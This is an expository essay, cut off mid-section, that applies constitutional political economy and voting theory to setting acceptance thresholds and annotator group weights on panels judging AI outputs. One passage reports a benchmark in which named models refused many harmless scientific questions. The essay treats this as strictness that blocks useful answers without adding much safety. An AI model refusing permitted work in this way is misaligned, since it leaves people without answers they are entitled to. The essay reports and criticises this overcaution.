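# Who may set acceptance thresholds and annotator weights for judging AI outputs

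## Two decisions: which outputs to accept, and by what rule

Developers of AI systems often ask panels of people, called annotators, to judge the systems' outputs. Annotators might decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe, or whether a comment is abusive enough for a filter to remove. They often disagree, so whoever runs the panel needs a decision rule that turns their judgments into one verdict. One common kind of rule has two parameters. The acceptance threshold is the share of total weight that must approve an output before it counts as acceptable. The group weight is how much one group of annotators, such as an age group or a profession, counts in that total.

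These parameters determine whose objection is enough to stop an output, so people who disagree about outputs have reason to disagree about the parameters too. Constitutional political economy, a field of economics, deals with disputes of this kind. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock founded it in 1962 with *The Calculus of Consent*, which holds that people can agree unanimously on a decision rule and then accept decisions under it that are not unanimous. They were writing about governments, so applying their idea to a panel that judges AI outputs extends their argument. Most of the relevant political theory and social choice theory (the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision) must be extended in the same way.

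### From judgments to a verdict

The usual rule is majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a practitioner typically pays several annotators to label each example, takes the majority's label as the truth and trains a model on it. This works well enough where people mostly agree. On contested tasks such as comment toxicity, misinformation and medical diagnosis, up to a third of expert annotators disagree with one another on an average example. Some projects state their threshold openly. In *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, annotators pick the likely harms in a described scenario, and a harm is kept if at least half of them selected it.

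Counting heads in this way gives every annotator the same weight, which means that a large group counts for more than a small one. A designer who wants to control the balance between groups can give each group a weight of its own. Write w(g) for the weight of group g, let the weights sum to 1, and let q stand for the threshold. The panel accepts an output when

sum of w(g) over all groups g that approve the output ≥ q.

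Voting theorists call this a weighted voting game and q the quota. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) uses it to model a parliament, where the parties are the groups and their seat counts are the weights. The formula takes a single yes or no from each group. Annotators within a group also disagree, so another rule, such as a majority vote among them, must first determine the group's judgment.

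*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* includes a case that shows how the choice of weights can decide whether an output is accepted. For that 2023 study, 104 raters in the United States judged a short exchange in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Thirty-five raters called the exchange safe, 61 called it unsafe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If each group decides by majority and "unsure" counts as approval, the White raters approve the exchange and the Black raters reject it. On a panel of these two groups, the verdict then depends only on whether the White raters' weight reaches the threshold. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but a larger sample would not remove the need to choose the weights.

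Gordon and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice across many items. In their method, a practitioner chooses the characteristics of the annotators on a simulated jury, and a model predicts how each juror would label a new comment. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the juries implied by a large existing dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the representation of non-White jurors and 31.5 times that of non-binary jurors. Switching to the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

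### Why unanimity accepts so little

A threshold of 1 requires every group's approval. This is attractive because no group has to put up with an output it rejected, and parts of AI development work this way. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) describes release decisions in which one failed critical check in a safety, legal or expert review blocks deployment.

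If every group must approve an output, adding a group can only shrink the set of accepted outputs. If each group approves 80% of outputs, and the groups judge independently, three groups will all approve about 51% of them and ten groups about 11%. With a threshold of 0.6 instead, ten equally weighted groups would accept about 97%. Real groups share many judgments, so the actual decline under unanimity should be slower. Still, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found disagreements between the majority and most of the demographic groups it examined. It compared models fitted to each group's labels with a model fitted to the majority's, and for most groups this turned up samples that the majority labelled safe and the group considered unsafe. Giving every group a veto would exclude all of these samples.

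Sometimes no arrangement satisfies every stakeholder. In an example from Choo and colleagues, a developer can divide use between two options, and two stakeholders each insist that a different option run at least 60% of the time, which is impossible because the shares cannot exceed 100%. In their other example, none of three options is acceptable to all three stakeholders on its own, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% meets everyone's minimum. A lack of unanimity may therefore be a reason to consider mixtures before changing the threshold. This suits a developer who can route users between several models. A panel judging one finished answer has nothing to mix, though it can ask for a rewrite.

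Bargaining makes unanimity even harder to reach. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock point out that when every voter's consent is required, each voter can hold out for the whole gain from an agreement. They thought agreement would then normally be "almost impossible". Annotators who only record what they think are not bargaining, so the main obstacle on a panel is likely to be honest disagreement. Holding out becomes a concern when representatives of the groups negotiate over guidelines or over the rule itself.

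Designers who find unanimity too strict can lower the threshold so that a single group's objection is no longer enough to block an output. They can also weight the groups so that some objections count more than others. The two adjustments interact, as a small example shows.

### One panel under four rules

Groups A, B and C judge six outputs. The table lists the groups that approve each output and the verdict under four rules, with the total approving weight in brackets. Where the weights are unequal, A has 0.5 and B and C have 0.25 each.

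| Output | Approving groups | Unanimity | Equal weights, threshold 0.6 | Unequal weights, threshold 0.6 | Unequal weights, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | accept | accept (1.00) | accept (1.00) | accept (1.00) |
| 2 | A, B | reject | accept (0.67) | accept (0.75) | accept (0.75) |
| 3 | A, C | reject | accept (0.67) | accept (0.75) | accept (0.75) |
| 4 | B, C | reject | accept (0.67) | reject (0.50) | accept (0.50) |
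| 5 | A | reject | reject (0.33) | reject (0.50) | accept (0.50) |
| 6 | C | reject | reject (0.33) | reject (0.25) | reject (0.25) |

Under unanimity, the panel accepts only output 1. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, any two groups can pass an output, so the panel accepts outputs 1 to 4. If A gets half the weight and the threshold stays the same, the panel rejects output 4, because B and C together reach only 0.5. A now has a veto, although it cannot pass an output by itself.

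Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 under these unequal weights removes A's veto, since B and C can now pass output 4 together. It also lets A pass an output alone, so output 5 is accepted even though B and C object. Under equal weights, the same reduction would change nothing. Two groups would still have to approve, since one group has a weight of 0.33 and two have 0.67 together. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weights, and a group with a weight of 0.5 may have a veto or the power to accept outputs alone, depending on the threshold.

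Political scientists have long known that a voter's share of the weight can differ from its share of the power. Oren and colleagues give the case of a parliament with three parties holding 50, 50 and 20 seats. Any two parties form a majority and no party has one alone, so the smallest party has as much power as the others. A standard measure of this power is the Shapley–Shubik index. If groups join a coalition one at a time, a group's index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival brings the coalition up to the threshold. In the panel with unequal weights and a threshold of 0.6, A is the decisive arrival in four of the six orders, so half the weight gives it two thirds of the power. If the threshold rises to 0.8 and the weights stay the same, every group becomes necessary and each has a third of the power.

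The index does not distinguish the power to block an output from the power to approve one. It still gives A two thirds at a threshold of 0.5, where A can pass an output alone but can no longer block one alone. This difference matters in deciding which power to give one group on a panel meant to keep harmful outputs from the public.

### The constitutional stage and the operating stage

At the constitutional stage, people choose the decision rule, which here consists of the threshold and the weights. They decide, for example, whether annotator A should have half the weight or a third. At the later operating stage, the panel uses that rule to accept or reject single outputs, such as output 4.

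Buchanan and Tullock compare the constitutional stage to players discussing the rules of a game before they play it. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular round, so each has a reason to look for rules that make a good game for everyone. This uncertainty about whether one will be on the winning or losing side of later decisions is called the veil of uncertainty, and it is why Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree more easily on rules than on those decisions.

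The word "constitutional" could be confused with its use in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that operate in buildings, distinguishes that method from Buchanan and Tullock's sense of the word and adopts their sense, which refers to choosing rules rather than making choices within them. Their sense is also the one that applies to setting a threshold or a set of weights.

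Writers on AI have begun to address these choices directly. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call the weighting of stakeholder groups a question of "meta-governance". They want it decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that technical arguments cannot override what the public has asked for. They also want collective agreement on deployment thresholds at the start of development. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review machine-learning systems that aggregate preferences. The unsolved problems they list include who should choose the weights in a learned rule and how others could contest the choice.

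Engineers can also go through the constitutional stage without noticing it, because a training method they choose for its statistical convenience may in effect be a voting rule. An and Du report that the standard way of training language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers has this effect when annotators differ in ways the training data do not record. The method then combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank.

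### Two questions and four positions

Distinguishing the stages raises the questions of who may set the threshold and the weights, and whether relaxing unanimity removes a conflict of values or only moves it to the stage where people choose the rule.

The example gives some support to both answers on relocation. Moving from unanimity to equal weights with a threshold of 0.6 raises the number of accepted outputs from one to four, and exactly one output passes against each group's judgment: output 4 for A, output 3 for B and output 2 for C. Groups that did not know in advance which outputs would come up might well consider this a fair exchange. But if A has already seen the list, it will notice that giving itself a weight of 0.5 would keep outputs 2 and 3 and reject output 4. The dispute about output 4 then becomes a dispute about A's weight, which makes it harder for outsiders to recognise.

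*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of disagreement over hateful and offensive posts, similarly hypothesizes that the current practice of averaging annotators' labels presents a value judgment as a fact. The evidence so far comes from one boundary between two labels in one dataset, with three annotators per post. An aggregation rule can hide a conflict of values, but a two-to-one split may also mean only that somebody misread the post.

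Four positions answer the two questions differently:

- Contractarians, following Buchanan and Tullock, hold that the people subject to the rule should choose it unanimously, and that such agreement makes later decisions by less than unanimity legitimate.
- Majoritarians reply that a requirement of unanimity protects whatever is already in place, and that a majority of equals should be able to set the rule and to change it.
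- Defenders of expert weighting want the weights to follow competence, so that annotators who judge more accurately count for more.
- Sceptics argue that to choose the rule is to choose the outcomes, so that the conflict returns at the constitutional stage, where people would need a further rule for settling it.

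## The contractarian position: agree on the rule unanimously, then decide by less

Buchanan and Tullock ask which collective decision rule a person would choose to live under. The person weighs two costs. The external cost is the loss they expect from decisions that others take against their will. The decision cost is the cost of reaching a decision, including the loss of good decisions that a group never reaches because its rule requires too much agreement. A higher threshold lowers the external cost and raises the decision cost, so the person looks for the threshold that minimizes their sum.

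### The cost of being overruled

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* writes the external cost to person i as Cᵢ = f(Nₐ), where Nₐ is the number of people in a group of N who must agree. Under the loosest rule, any one member can commit everybody. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that repairs a street whenever a resident asks and pays for it from property tax. Each resident gets the whole benefit of repairing their own street but pays only a small part of the bill, so residents order too many repairs and everyone pays for other people's roads. If two residents must agree, fewer unwanted repairs go through, and the expected external cost keeps falling as more people must agree. It reaches zero when everyone must agree, because nobody will consent to a loss they can prevent.

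Any threshold below unanimity leaves some external cost. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's seventh chapter, gives the case of an oil field with many owners. An owner with unusually modern equipment may favour collective limits on drilling, because the other owners' drilling harms him, and still lose the vote on the size of the quotas. He may be better off than he was without limits, but the majority has imposed a cost on him. Economists had studied at length the external costs that private firms impose, but Buchanan and Tullock thought their colleagues had almost entirely overlooked those that majorities impose.

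The function depends on how many people must agree but doesn't specify who they are, so it is relevant to choosing an acceptance threshold but gives no guidance on group weights.

### The cost of reaching agreement

The decision cost, Dᵢ = f(Nₐ), rises with the number of people who must agree, and Buchanan and Tullock expect it to rise steeply as that number approaches the whole group. Their eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, traces this to bargaining. Two people who could both gain from a trade still have to divide the gain, so each hides how much they want the deal in the hope of better terms. When a third person must also agree, each needs the consent of two others and becomes more reluctant to make concessions.

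A looser rule reduces the bargaining needed to reach agreement because it makes members replaceable. If all 51 members of a group must agree, each can hold out for more. If any 51 out of 100 will do, a member who asks too much can be replaced by one of the other 49. Some towns had a "20 per cent protest rule", under which a fifth of the nearby property owners could block a change in land use. A stubborn owner offered compensation would hesitate to refuse it, since he might not find enough others to join his protest.

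Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested the argument on 48 Oxford students, who divided £20 in groups of three. Whenever a proposal failed, the pot shrank by a tenth. Under majority rule 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap is expected, because three people are less likely to say yes than two. But individuals also became more stubborn when they had a veto. In theory a player should be roughly indifferent between taking 30% of the pot and waiting for the next round. Students turned down 48% of offers at about that level under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. For more generous offers the rule made no difference.

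In a follow-up with groups of three and seven, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg found that first proposals failed more often in the larger groups and more often under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock had predicted both effects and inferred that small groups can reasonably use stricter rules than large ones, since a majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000, while a bad decision may hurt a member equally in either group.

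### The best threshold for a panel of ten

The two functions normally add up to a U-shaped curve, and the person's preferred rule is at its lowest point. Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without numbers, but a small example shows how the minimum arises.

The table models a panel of ten equally weighted annotators, k of whom must approve an output. The external cost is (10 − k)² and the decision cost is 0.05k³. These formulas are invented, but they have the shapes that Buchanan and Tullock assumed. The last column multiplies the external cost by five to represent outputs that could do severe harm.

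| Approvals needed (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total for severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.00 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 131.25 |
| 6 | 16.00 | 10.80 | 26.80 | 90.80 |
| 7 | 9.00 | 17.15 | **26.15** | 62.15 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 25.60 | 29.60 | 45.60 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 36.45 | 37.45 | **41.45** |
| 10 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

For ordinary outputs the best rule is seven approvals out of ten, at a total cost of 26.15. Unanimity eliminates the external cost but nearly doubles the total. A simple majority of six does almost as well as seven, but only because of the numbers in this example. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a majority. It would stand out only if one of the curves had a sharp kink at the halfway point, and they saw no reason to expect one.

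For severe harms, the lowest-cost rule shifts to nine approvals, at a cost of 41.45. If the external cost were 14 times as high as for ordinary outputs, unanimity would become the best rule.

Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to want stricter rules for more serious matters. Their main example is a decision that changes existing property rights. Someone who fears confiscation will accept long and difficult negotiations in return for something close to a veto. They therefore thought it rational for a group to use different rules for different classes of decisions. Georg Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, adds that people might unanimously choose supermajority requirements, guaranteed rights or independent courts to protect themselves against the worst decisions a majority could make.

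An AI panel could follow the same principle, with one threshold for merely rude answers and a higher one for answers that could help somebody make a poison. Some evidence suggests that a single threshold does not suit every kind of harm. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) evaluates a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness. Stricter settings let fewer harmful prompts through but blocked more legitimate ones, and the size of this trade-off differed greatly between two collections of harmful prompts. Separate thresholds require somebody to sort outputs by kind of harm first, and people may disagree about the sorting too.

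In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested whether people's choice of rule responds to the two costs. Seventeen groups of five had to pick a point on a grid, and each member lost money in proportion to its distance from their own ideal point. Each vote the proposer collected also cost a fee. Before members knew their ideal points, each group decided how many yes votes a proposal would need. Members asked for 2.18 votes on average when distance was cheap and votes were expensive, and 3.66 in the opposite case, but no group adopted unanimity.

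The two costs had unequal effects. A fivefold increase in the distance penalty raised the average from 2.78 to 3.66 votes with the lowest fee, but only from 2.18 to 2.31 with the highest. Participants apparently chose more protection only when the fee was low. Because the experimenters set both costs, the result supports the claim that people respond to such costs but does not show what those costs are on a real panel. It also does not show that groups would agree on a rule unanimously, because the instructions gave an example in which three of the five members were enough to adopt one.

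### Why people might agree on a rule

People will estimate the two costs differently, but Buchanan and Tullock still expect agreement because of the veil of uncertainty, behind which people can't be sure whose interests a rule will serve. Each person's own interest is then to choose as if they could end up in any position, and *The Rule of Unanimity* observes that a purely selfish person and a purely altruistic one may behave identically at this stage. People may still disagree about how a rule would work in practice, but Buchanan and Tullock thought discussion could settle those disagreements.

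In this argument, each person asks only whether their gains from the decisions they win would outweigh their losses from the decisions they lose, so nobody has to compare their own welfare with other people's. Since everybody can make this calculation, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that departures from unanimity "may command unanimous consent". In a footnote they stress the word "may", because people whose wants differ sharply might fail to agree even on a rule.

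The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own characteristics. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) describes Buchanan's version as less stylised because it relies on people's uncertainty about their future circumstances. An essay on the economics website Econlib gives Buchanan's standard example, the rules on who is liable for an accident. People know a great deal about themselves but not whether they will cause an accident or be the victim of one, so nearly all could agree on a liability rule.

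Georg Vanberg explains that rules in particular should produce this uncertainty because they usually stay in force for a long time, and people know less about their interests in the distant future than about their interests today. He expects that people choosing a constitution would all agree not to require unanimity in everyday politics, because it would be too cumbersome.

The veil has limits. Buchanan and Tullock list six conditions under which a person would support a partisan rule, and they make an exception for societies split into lasting blocs. They also assume that the rule itself is chosen unanimously, which avoids the question of what rule should govern that choice. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an Econlib article on a later book by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan, calls it an open question whether uncertainty is enough to justify relying on unanimity.

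For an AI panel, it matters when people choose the threshold. If they choose it before a model exists, nobody has seen the model's outputs. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* relies on this kind of ignorance and treats it as a permanent feature of the buildings in which its agents would operate. But groups that have already judged thousands of outputs from an earlier model know roughly how often they object and how often others object with them, so they can guess which threshold would suit them.

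### Three groups give up unanimity

Groups A, B and C from the earlier example can make the comparison that Buchanan and Tullock describe. The table shows on how many of the six outputs the panel's verdict matches each group's own judgment.

| Group | Matches under unanimity | Matches with equal weights, threshold 0.6 | Verdicts that now match | Verdict that no longer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
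| A | 3 | 4 | outputs 2 and 3 | output 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | outputs 2 and 4 | output 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | outputs 3 and 4 | output 2 |

All three groups gain from the change, so all three have reason to vote for it. They would agree even after seeing the full list, so the veil is unnecessary in this case. Buchanan and Tullock argue more generally in their seventh chapter that it can be rational for everyone to adopt a looser rule for a whole series of decisions, even though some of those decisions will leave somebody worse off.

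The result depends on two features of the example. First, the count treats an unwanted acceptance as no worse than an unwanted rejection. Each group gets two outputs it wanted and one it did not, so the trade is worthwhile only if an unwanted acceptance is less than twice as bad as an unwanted rejection. That is plausible for jokes in questionable taste, but all three groups might prefer to keep unanimity for instructions that could get somebody killed.

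The other feature is that the disagreements are evenly spread. If the list contained three outputs like output 4, which only A rejects, A would lose three matches and gain two. A group that expects to be outvoted often has good reason to keep its veto.

### What changes when the voters are annotators

Annotators do not bargain, so much of the decision cost in the book does not arise on a panel. Miller and Vanberg (2014) give three reasons why decision costs may rise as the required agreement grows. There are more people to consult, and it is less likely that all of them agree. Members also have more incentive to withhold their consent, which is the only one of the three reasons that depends on bargaining.

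If every annotator judges every output anyway, the threshold barely affects how much panel time is needed, although a strict threshold sends more outputs back for rewriting and a second judgment. The main drawback of a stricter threshold is that it rejects more useful outputs.

Without bargaining, the best threshold should be somewhat higher. If bargaining accounts for half the decision cost on the panel of ten, removing it leaves a decision cost of 0.025k³ and raises the best threshold for ordinary outputs from seven approvals to eight.

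But annotators also forgo a benefit of the bargaining in the book, where people who gain from a decision can compensate those who lose. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If cleaner air is worth more to the residents than smoke control costs the factory, a tax on the residents can pay for the equipment and everybody can agree. If such deals cost nothing to arrange, unanimity never blocks a worthwhile decision. This is why *The Costs of Decision-Making* calls the cost of securing everyone's consent "the only reason" to accept less than unanimity.

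Miller and Vanberg discuss a 1998 objection by the economist J. M. Guttman, who argued that unanimity could block a project that greatly benefits a majority and slightly harms a minority. They reply that such a project yields enough to compensate the minority, so some version of it could pass unanimously. This reply does not help a panel that votes on finished answers, because its members have nothing to offer one another. Under a unanimity rule, an answer that is very useful to nine groups and slightly annoying to the tenth fails. Annotators therefore have a reason to relax unanimity even if nobody holds out.

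AI developers would lose some labels if they required their judges to be unanimous. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three language models on whether another model refused a request or complied with it. The three judges were unanimous less often on open-ended safety prompts than on multiple-choice questions. Under a unanimity rule, the items on which they split two to one would have had no label.

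Many useful answers can be at stake. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, found that GPT-5.4 refused 26% of harmless scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and only 54.5% of the harmful ones. These figures are for single models, so they do not measure what a panel would lose, but they show that strictness can block many useful answers without adding much safety.

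*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) comes closest to Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off. Its method combines several models, releases an output when the safe ones overlap enough, and otherwise abstains. A single parameter trades the risk of an unsafe output against the rate of abstention. The researchers prove that this trade-off is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither can be reduced without increasing the other.

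The method fails if all the models produce unsafe outputs for a prompt. Human panels have a similar weakness. In the book, unanimity reduces the external cost to zero because everyone a decision affects has a vote. But most people who will read a chatbot's answers are not on the panel, so even a unanimous panel can approve something that harms them.

In AI evaluation, the two costs also fall on different people. The developer pays for the panel and loses customers when useful answers are blocked, while users and third parties suffer most of the harm from bad answers. Buchanan and Tullock's chooser bears both costs and so has a reason to balance them, but a developer that minimised only its own costs would probably set the threshold too low for users and third parties. Applying the contractarian argument properly would require giving those people, or their representatives, a part in choosing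 the rule.

### When the best threshold is not in the middle

The panel of ten has a single best threshold between the extremes because the formulas guarantee one. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that Buchanan and Tullock's result depends on convex curves, meaning that each additional person whose agreement is required reduces the external cost by less than the one before and raises the decision cost by more. If both curves bend the other way, the total cost is lowest at one of the two ends, so the best choice is either unanimity or no collective decision at all.

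Nguyen argues that both curves could bend this way. For decisions about property rights, Buchanan and Tullock drew an external cost that stays high until almost everyone must agree, then drops sharply. The decision cost may rise more slowly once most voters have agreed, because the rest are then easier to persuade.

On an AI panel, the external cost could take this form when very few annotators can recognise a harm. Suppose each harmful output contains an allusion that only one of the ten annotators understands, a different annotator each time, and the other nine approve it. Every such output then passes at any threshold k from 1 to 9, so the external cost is constant over that range and falls to zero at 10. With the decision cost from the earlier example, the best rule is unanimity if the external cost below unanimity is above 49.95, and a single approval if it is less. Raising the requirement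 from five approvals to nine would lose useful outputs without protecting anyone.

The loss of useful outputs need not follow a convex curve either. If ten groups each approve 80% of outputs independently, raising the requirement from seven approvals to eight excludes another 20% of all outputs. Going from eight to nine excludes a further 30%, and going from nine to ten about 27%, although the bargaining argument predicts the steepest rise at this last step. A developer could plot this curve for a real panel from its past votes. The external cost is harder to measure, since it depends on how badly outputs would hurt the people who rejected them.

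Nguyen interprets the other extreme, where no agreement is necessary, as private choice. For AI, this would mean giving up the common verdict and letting users or communities set their own filters. Buchanan and Tullock similarly thought that communities with sharp internal differences should decide fewer things collectively, because their members need the protection of near-unanimity but would find its decision costs too high. Private filters are reasonable where an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but they don't protect the victim of a weapon that a chatbot helped someone else build.

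There may also be several best thresholds. If the decision cost rises by as much as the external cost falls, the total stays constant and every threshold is equally good. Nguyen concedes that this exact case is unrealistic, but near-ties are easy to find. On the panel of ten, six approvals cost only 0.65 more than seven, a difference too small to measure. The choice of measure can matter more than such small differences. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the best setting was 0.60 when the researchers scored how well the filter identified harmful prompts, and 0.74 when they scored the system's final decisions on both harmful and safe prompts. Nguyen concludes that when the costs do not single out one threshold, a group has to rely on some other standard or bargain again over the rule.

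## The majoritarian position: unanimity protects whatever is already in place

When costs alone do not settle the threshold, majoritarians judge a rule by how often it gives people the verdict they wanted. By this measure, a simple majority beats every stricter or looser rule, as long as a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad. Majoritarians also object to where the contractarians begin, because if a new rule needs everyone's consent, anyone who does well under the old rule can keep it in force.

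### Why a simple majority satisfies the most people

The political scientist Douglas Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considers a committee member, "Ego", who does not know which proposals will come up. Ego is disappointed when the committee rejects a proposal Ego favours or adopts one Ego opposes. Rae looks for the rule that makes these disappointments as rare as possible.

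The table applies his approach to a panel of five annotators who judge independently and are each as likely to approve an output as to object. It shows how often the panel's verdict is the one Ego wants.

| Approvals needed | When Ego approves | When Ego objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.3% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 31.3% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 68.8% | **68.8%** |
| 4 | 31.3% | 93.8% | 62.5% |
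| 5 | 6.3% | 100% | 53.1% |

Under unanimity, no output that Ego rejects is ever accepted, but an output that Ego approves passes only one time in 16. Overall, Ego does best when three approvals are enough. Taylor (1969, *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*) proved that simple majority is the only rule with this advantage.

In 1972 Badger and Curtis studied people whose chances of approving differ. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) builds on their model, in which a voter scores 1 for a decision they wanted and 0 for one they did not. Even when those chances differ, simple majority maximises the sum of everyone's expected scores. If m of n annotators approve an output, accepting it satisfies m people and rejecting it satisfies n − m. Simple majority always picks the decision that satisfies more people, so no other rule can satisfy more on that output. Because this holds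 for every split, it also holds on average, however likely each split is.

The result concerns the total across everyone. When everybody has the same prospects, each person expects an equal share of that total, so majority rule is also best for each of them. A selfish person behind the veil of uncertainty would then choose it. Someone who objects to almost everything would do better under a stricter rule, which affects whether majority rule would survive a vote on whether to keep it.

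### What a threshold implies about objections

The assumption of equal losses is often implausible for AI outputs. A user who doesn't get a useful chemistry answer loses some time, whereas a bad chemistry answer could injure somebody. The objection ratio λ measures this difference as the loss to an objector from a wrong acceptance divided by the loss to a supporter from a wrong rejection.

Let s be the share of annotators who approve, and set a supporter's loss at 1. Per member of the panel, rejecting the output costs supporters s, and accepting it costs objectors λ(1 − s). Acceptance does more good than harm when

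s > λ(1 − s), or equivalently s > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the approving share must exceed 1/2, which is the majority result. It must exceed 3/4 with λ = 3 and 9/10 with λ = 9. Rae noticed that people could weigh the two disappointments differently, and suggested that a conservative would mind an unwanted change more than unwanted stability. In the formula, such a person has a λ above 1.

When groups A, B and C moved from unanimity to equal weights with a threshold of 0.6, each got two more outputs it wanted and one it did not, a net gain of 2 − λ. They break even at λ = 2, and at λ = 3 all of them prefer unanimity. The formula gives the same result, since two of the three groups make up 2/3 of the panel, which equals the threshold for λ = 2 and is below the threshold for λ = 3.

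A threshold of q thus counts each objection as heavily as q/(1 − q) votes in favour. The ECHO framework, with its threshold of one half, in effect treats wrongly listing a harm and wrongly dropping one as equally bad. *Counting the Many*, Melissa Schwartzberg's critique of supermajority rules, describes a referendum in British Columbia in which electoral reform needed 60% of the vote and got 57.7%. That threshold counted each No vote as heavily as one and a half Yes votes. The reform would have passed if the ratio had been below about 1.36.

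Requiring unanimity gives each objection more weight as the panel grows. With ten annotators, unanimity is the best rule only if one person's loss from a wrong acceptance outweighs the losses of nine people from a wrong rejection. With 100 annotators, it must outweigh the losses of 99. A developer that doubles its panel and keeps the rule roughly doubles the weight of an objection, perhaps without meaning to.

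### When people do not lose equally

The derivation adds one person's losses to another's, so it assumes these losses are comparable. Buchanan and Tullock avoided this assumption by having each person weigh only their own gains and losses. Rae set aside the problem of intensity in 1969 because he found it theoretically intractable.

The formula also assumes one λ for everyone. Suppose instead that person i loses gᵢ from a wrong rejection and lᵢ from a wrong acceptance. The panel should accept an output when the sum of gᵢ over its supporters exceeds the sum of lᵢ over its objectors. Adding the supporters' lᵢ to both sides gives

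sum of (gᵢ + lᵢ) over supporters > sum of lᵢ over everyone.

This is a weighted vote. Each person's weight is proportional to their total stake in the decision, gᵢ + lᵢ, and the threshold is the sum of all lᵢ divided by the sum of all stakes.

Suppose group A loses 5 from an unwanted acceptance, B and C lose 1 each, and every group loses 1 from an unwanted rejection. The stakes are 6, 2 and 2, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.7. The panel accepts outputs 1, 2 and 3 and rejects the others, as it did when A had half the weight and the threshold was 0.6. Unequal weights can therefore be justified if one group has more at stake, but A also has a clear motive to exaggerate its losses.

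Majority rule can be the best choice even when some people care more about the outcome than others. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) studies people who do not yet know which option they will prefer or how strongly. In many settings that treat people and options symmetrically, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected satisfaction of any anonymous rule under which nobody gains by voting insincerely. In some settings where people's preferences are correlated, another such rule is better for everyone.

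A panel that votes by majority on one answer at a time can also approve two answers and reject a more moderate one between them. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) studies how to combine people's views of the range they find acceptable, and mentions a developer asking whether a language model's answer leans too far to the political left or right. In one of Miller's examples, three people accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. A majority accepts the points from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but rejects everything between 3 and 4. Miller's alternative combines the lower and upper limits separately and accepts the whole range from 2 to 5. This removes the gap, but it accepts some answers that two of the three people reject.

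Schwartzberg defends majority rule by arguing that a democracy should presume citizens' judgments to be of equal merit, and that a rule which gives some judgments more influence fails to treat people with equal respect. This argument doesn't require adding up losses, so it applies even if nobody can measure λ. It is harder to apply to a safety threshold, where the purpose may be to count objections more heavily. Schwartzberg does accept that the bias of a supermajority rule can have a moral or epistemic justification, as in jury trials.

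### How a veto favours the default

A majoritarian can accept a threshold of 0.9 for outputs that might help a poisoner, because a high objection ratio justifies it. Majoritarians disagree more deeply with contractarians about the constitutional stage, where Buchanan and Tullock require unanimous agreement on the rule itself. If people don't agree, the default stays in force, so anyone who gains from it can protect it by refusing every alternative.

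*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) argues that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. When one person wants an output released and another wants it withheld, they cannot both have a veto, because one of the two outcomes must occur. Unanimity gives the veto to whoever prefers the default. Rae's notes give the example of an owner who may refuse to give up a twenty-seventh fur coat to pay for feeding someone else's sick child.

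Buchanan and Tullock count the good decisions that a group fails to reach as decision costs. This makes unanimity look like the ideal rule and blocked decisions look like a practical drawback. But the loss to a person who needed a blocked decision is just as real as a loss that a majority imposes.

Brian Barry warned in *Political Argument* (1965) that groups could also use a veto to hold up worthwhile projects until they received some privilege in return.

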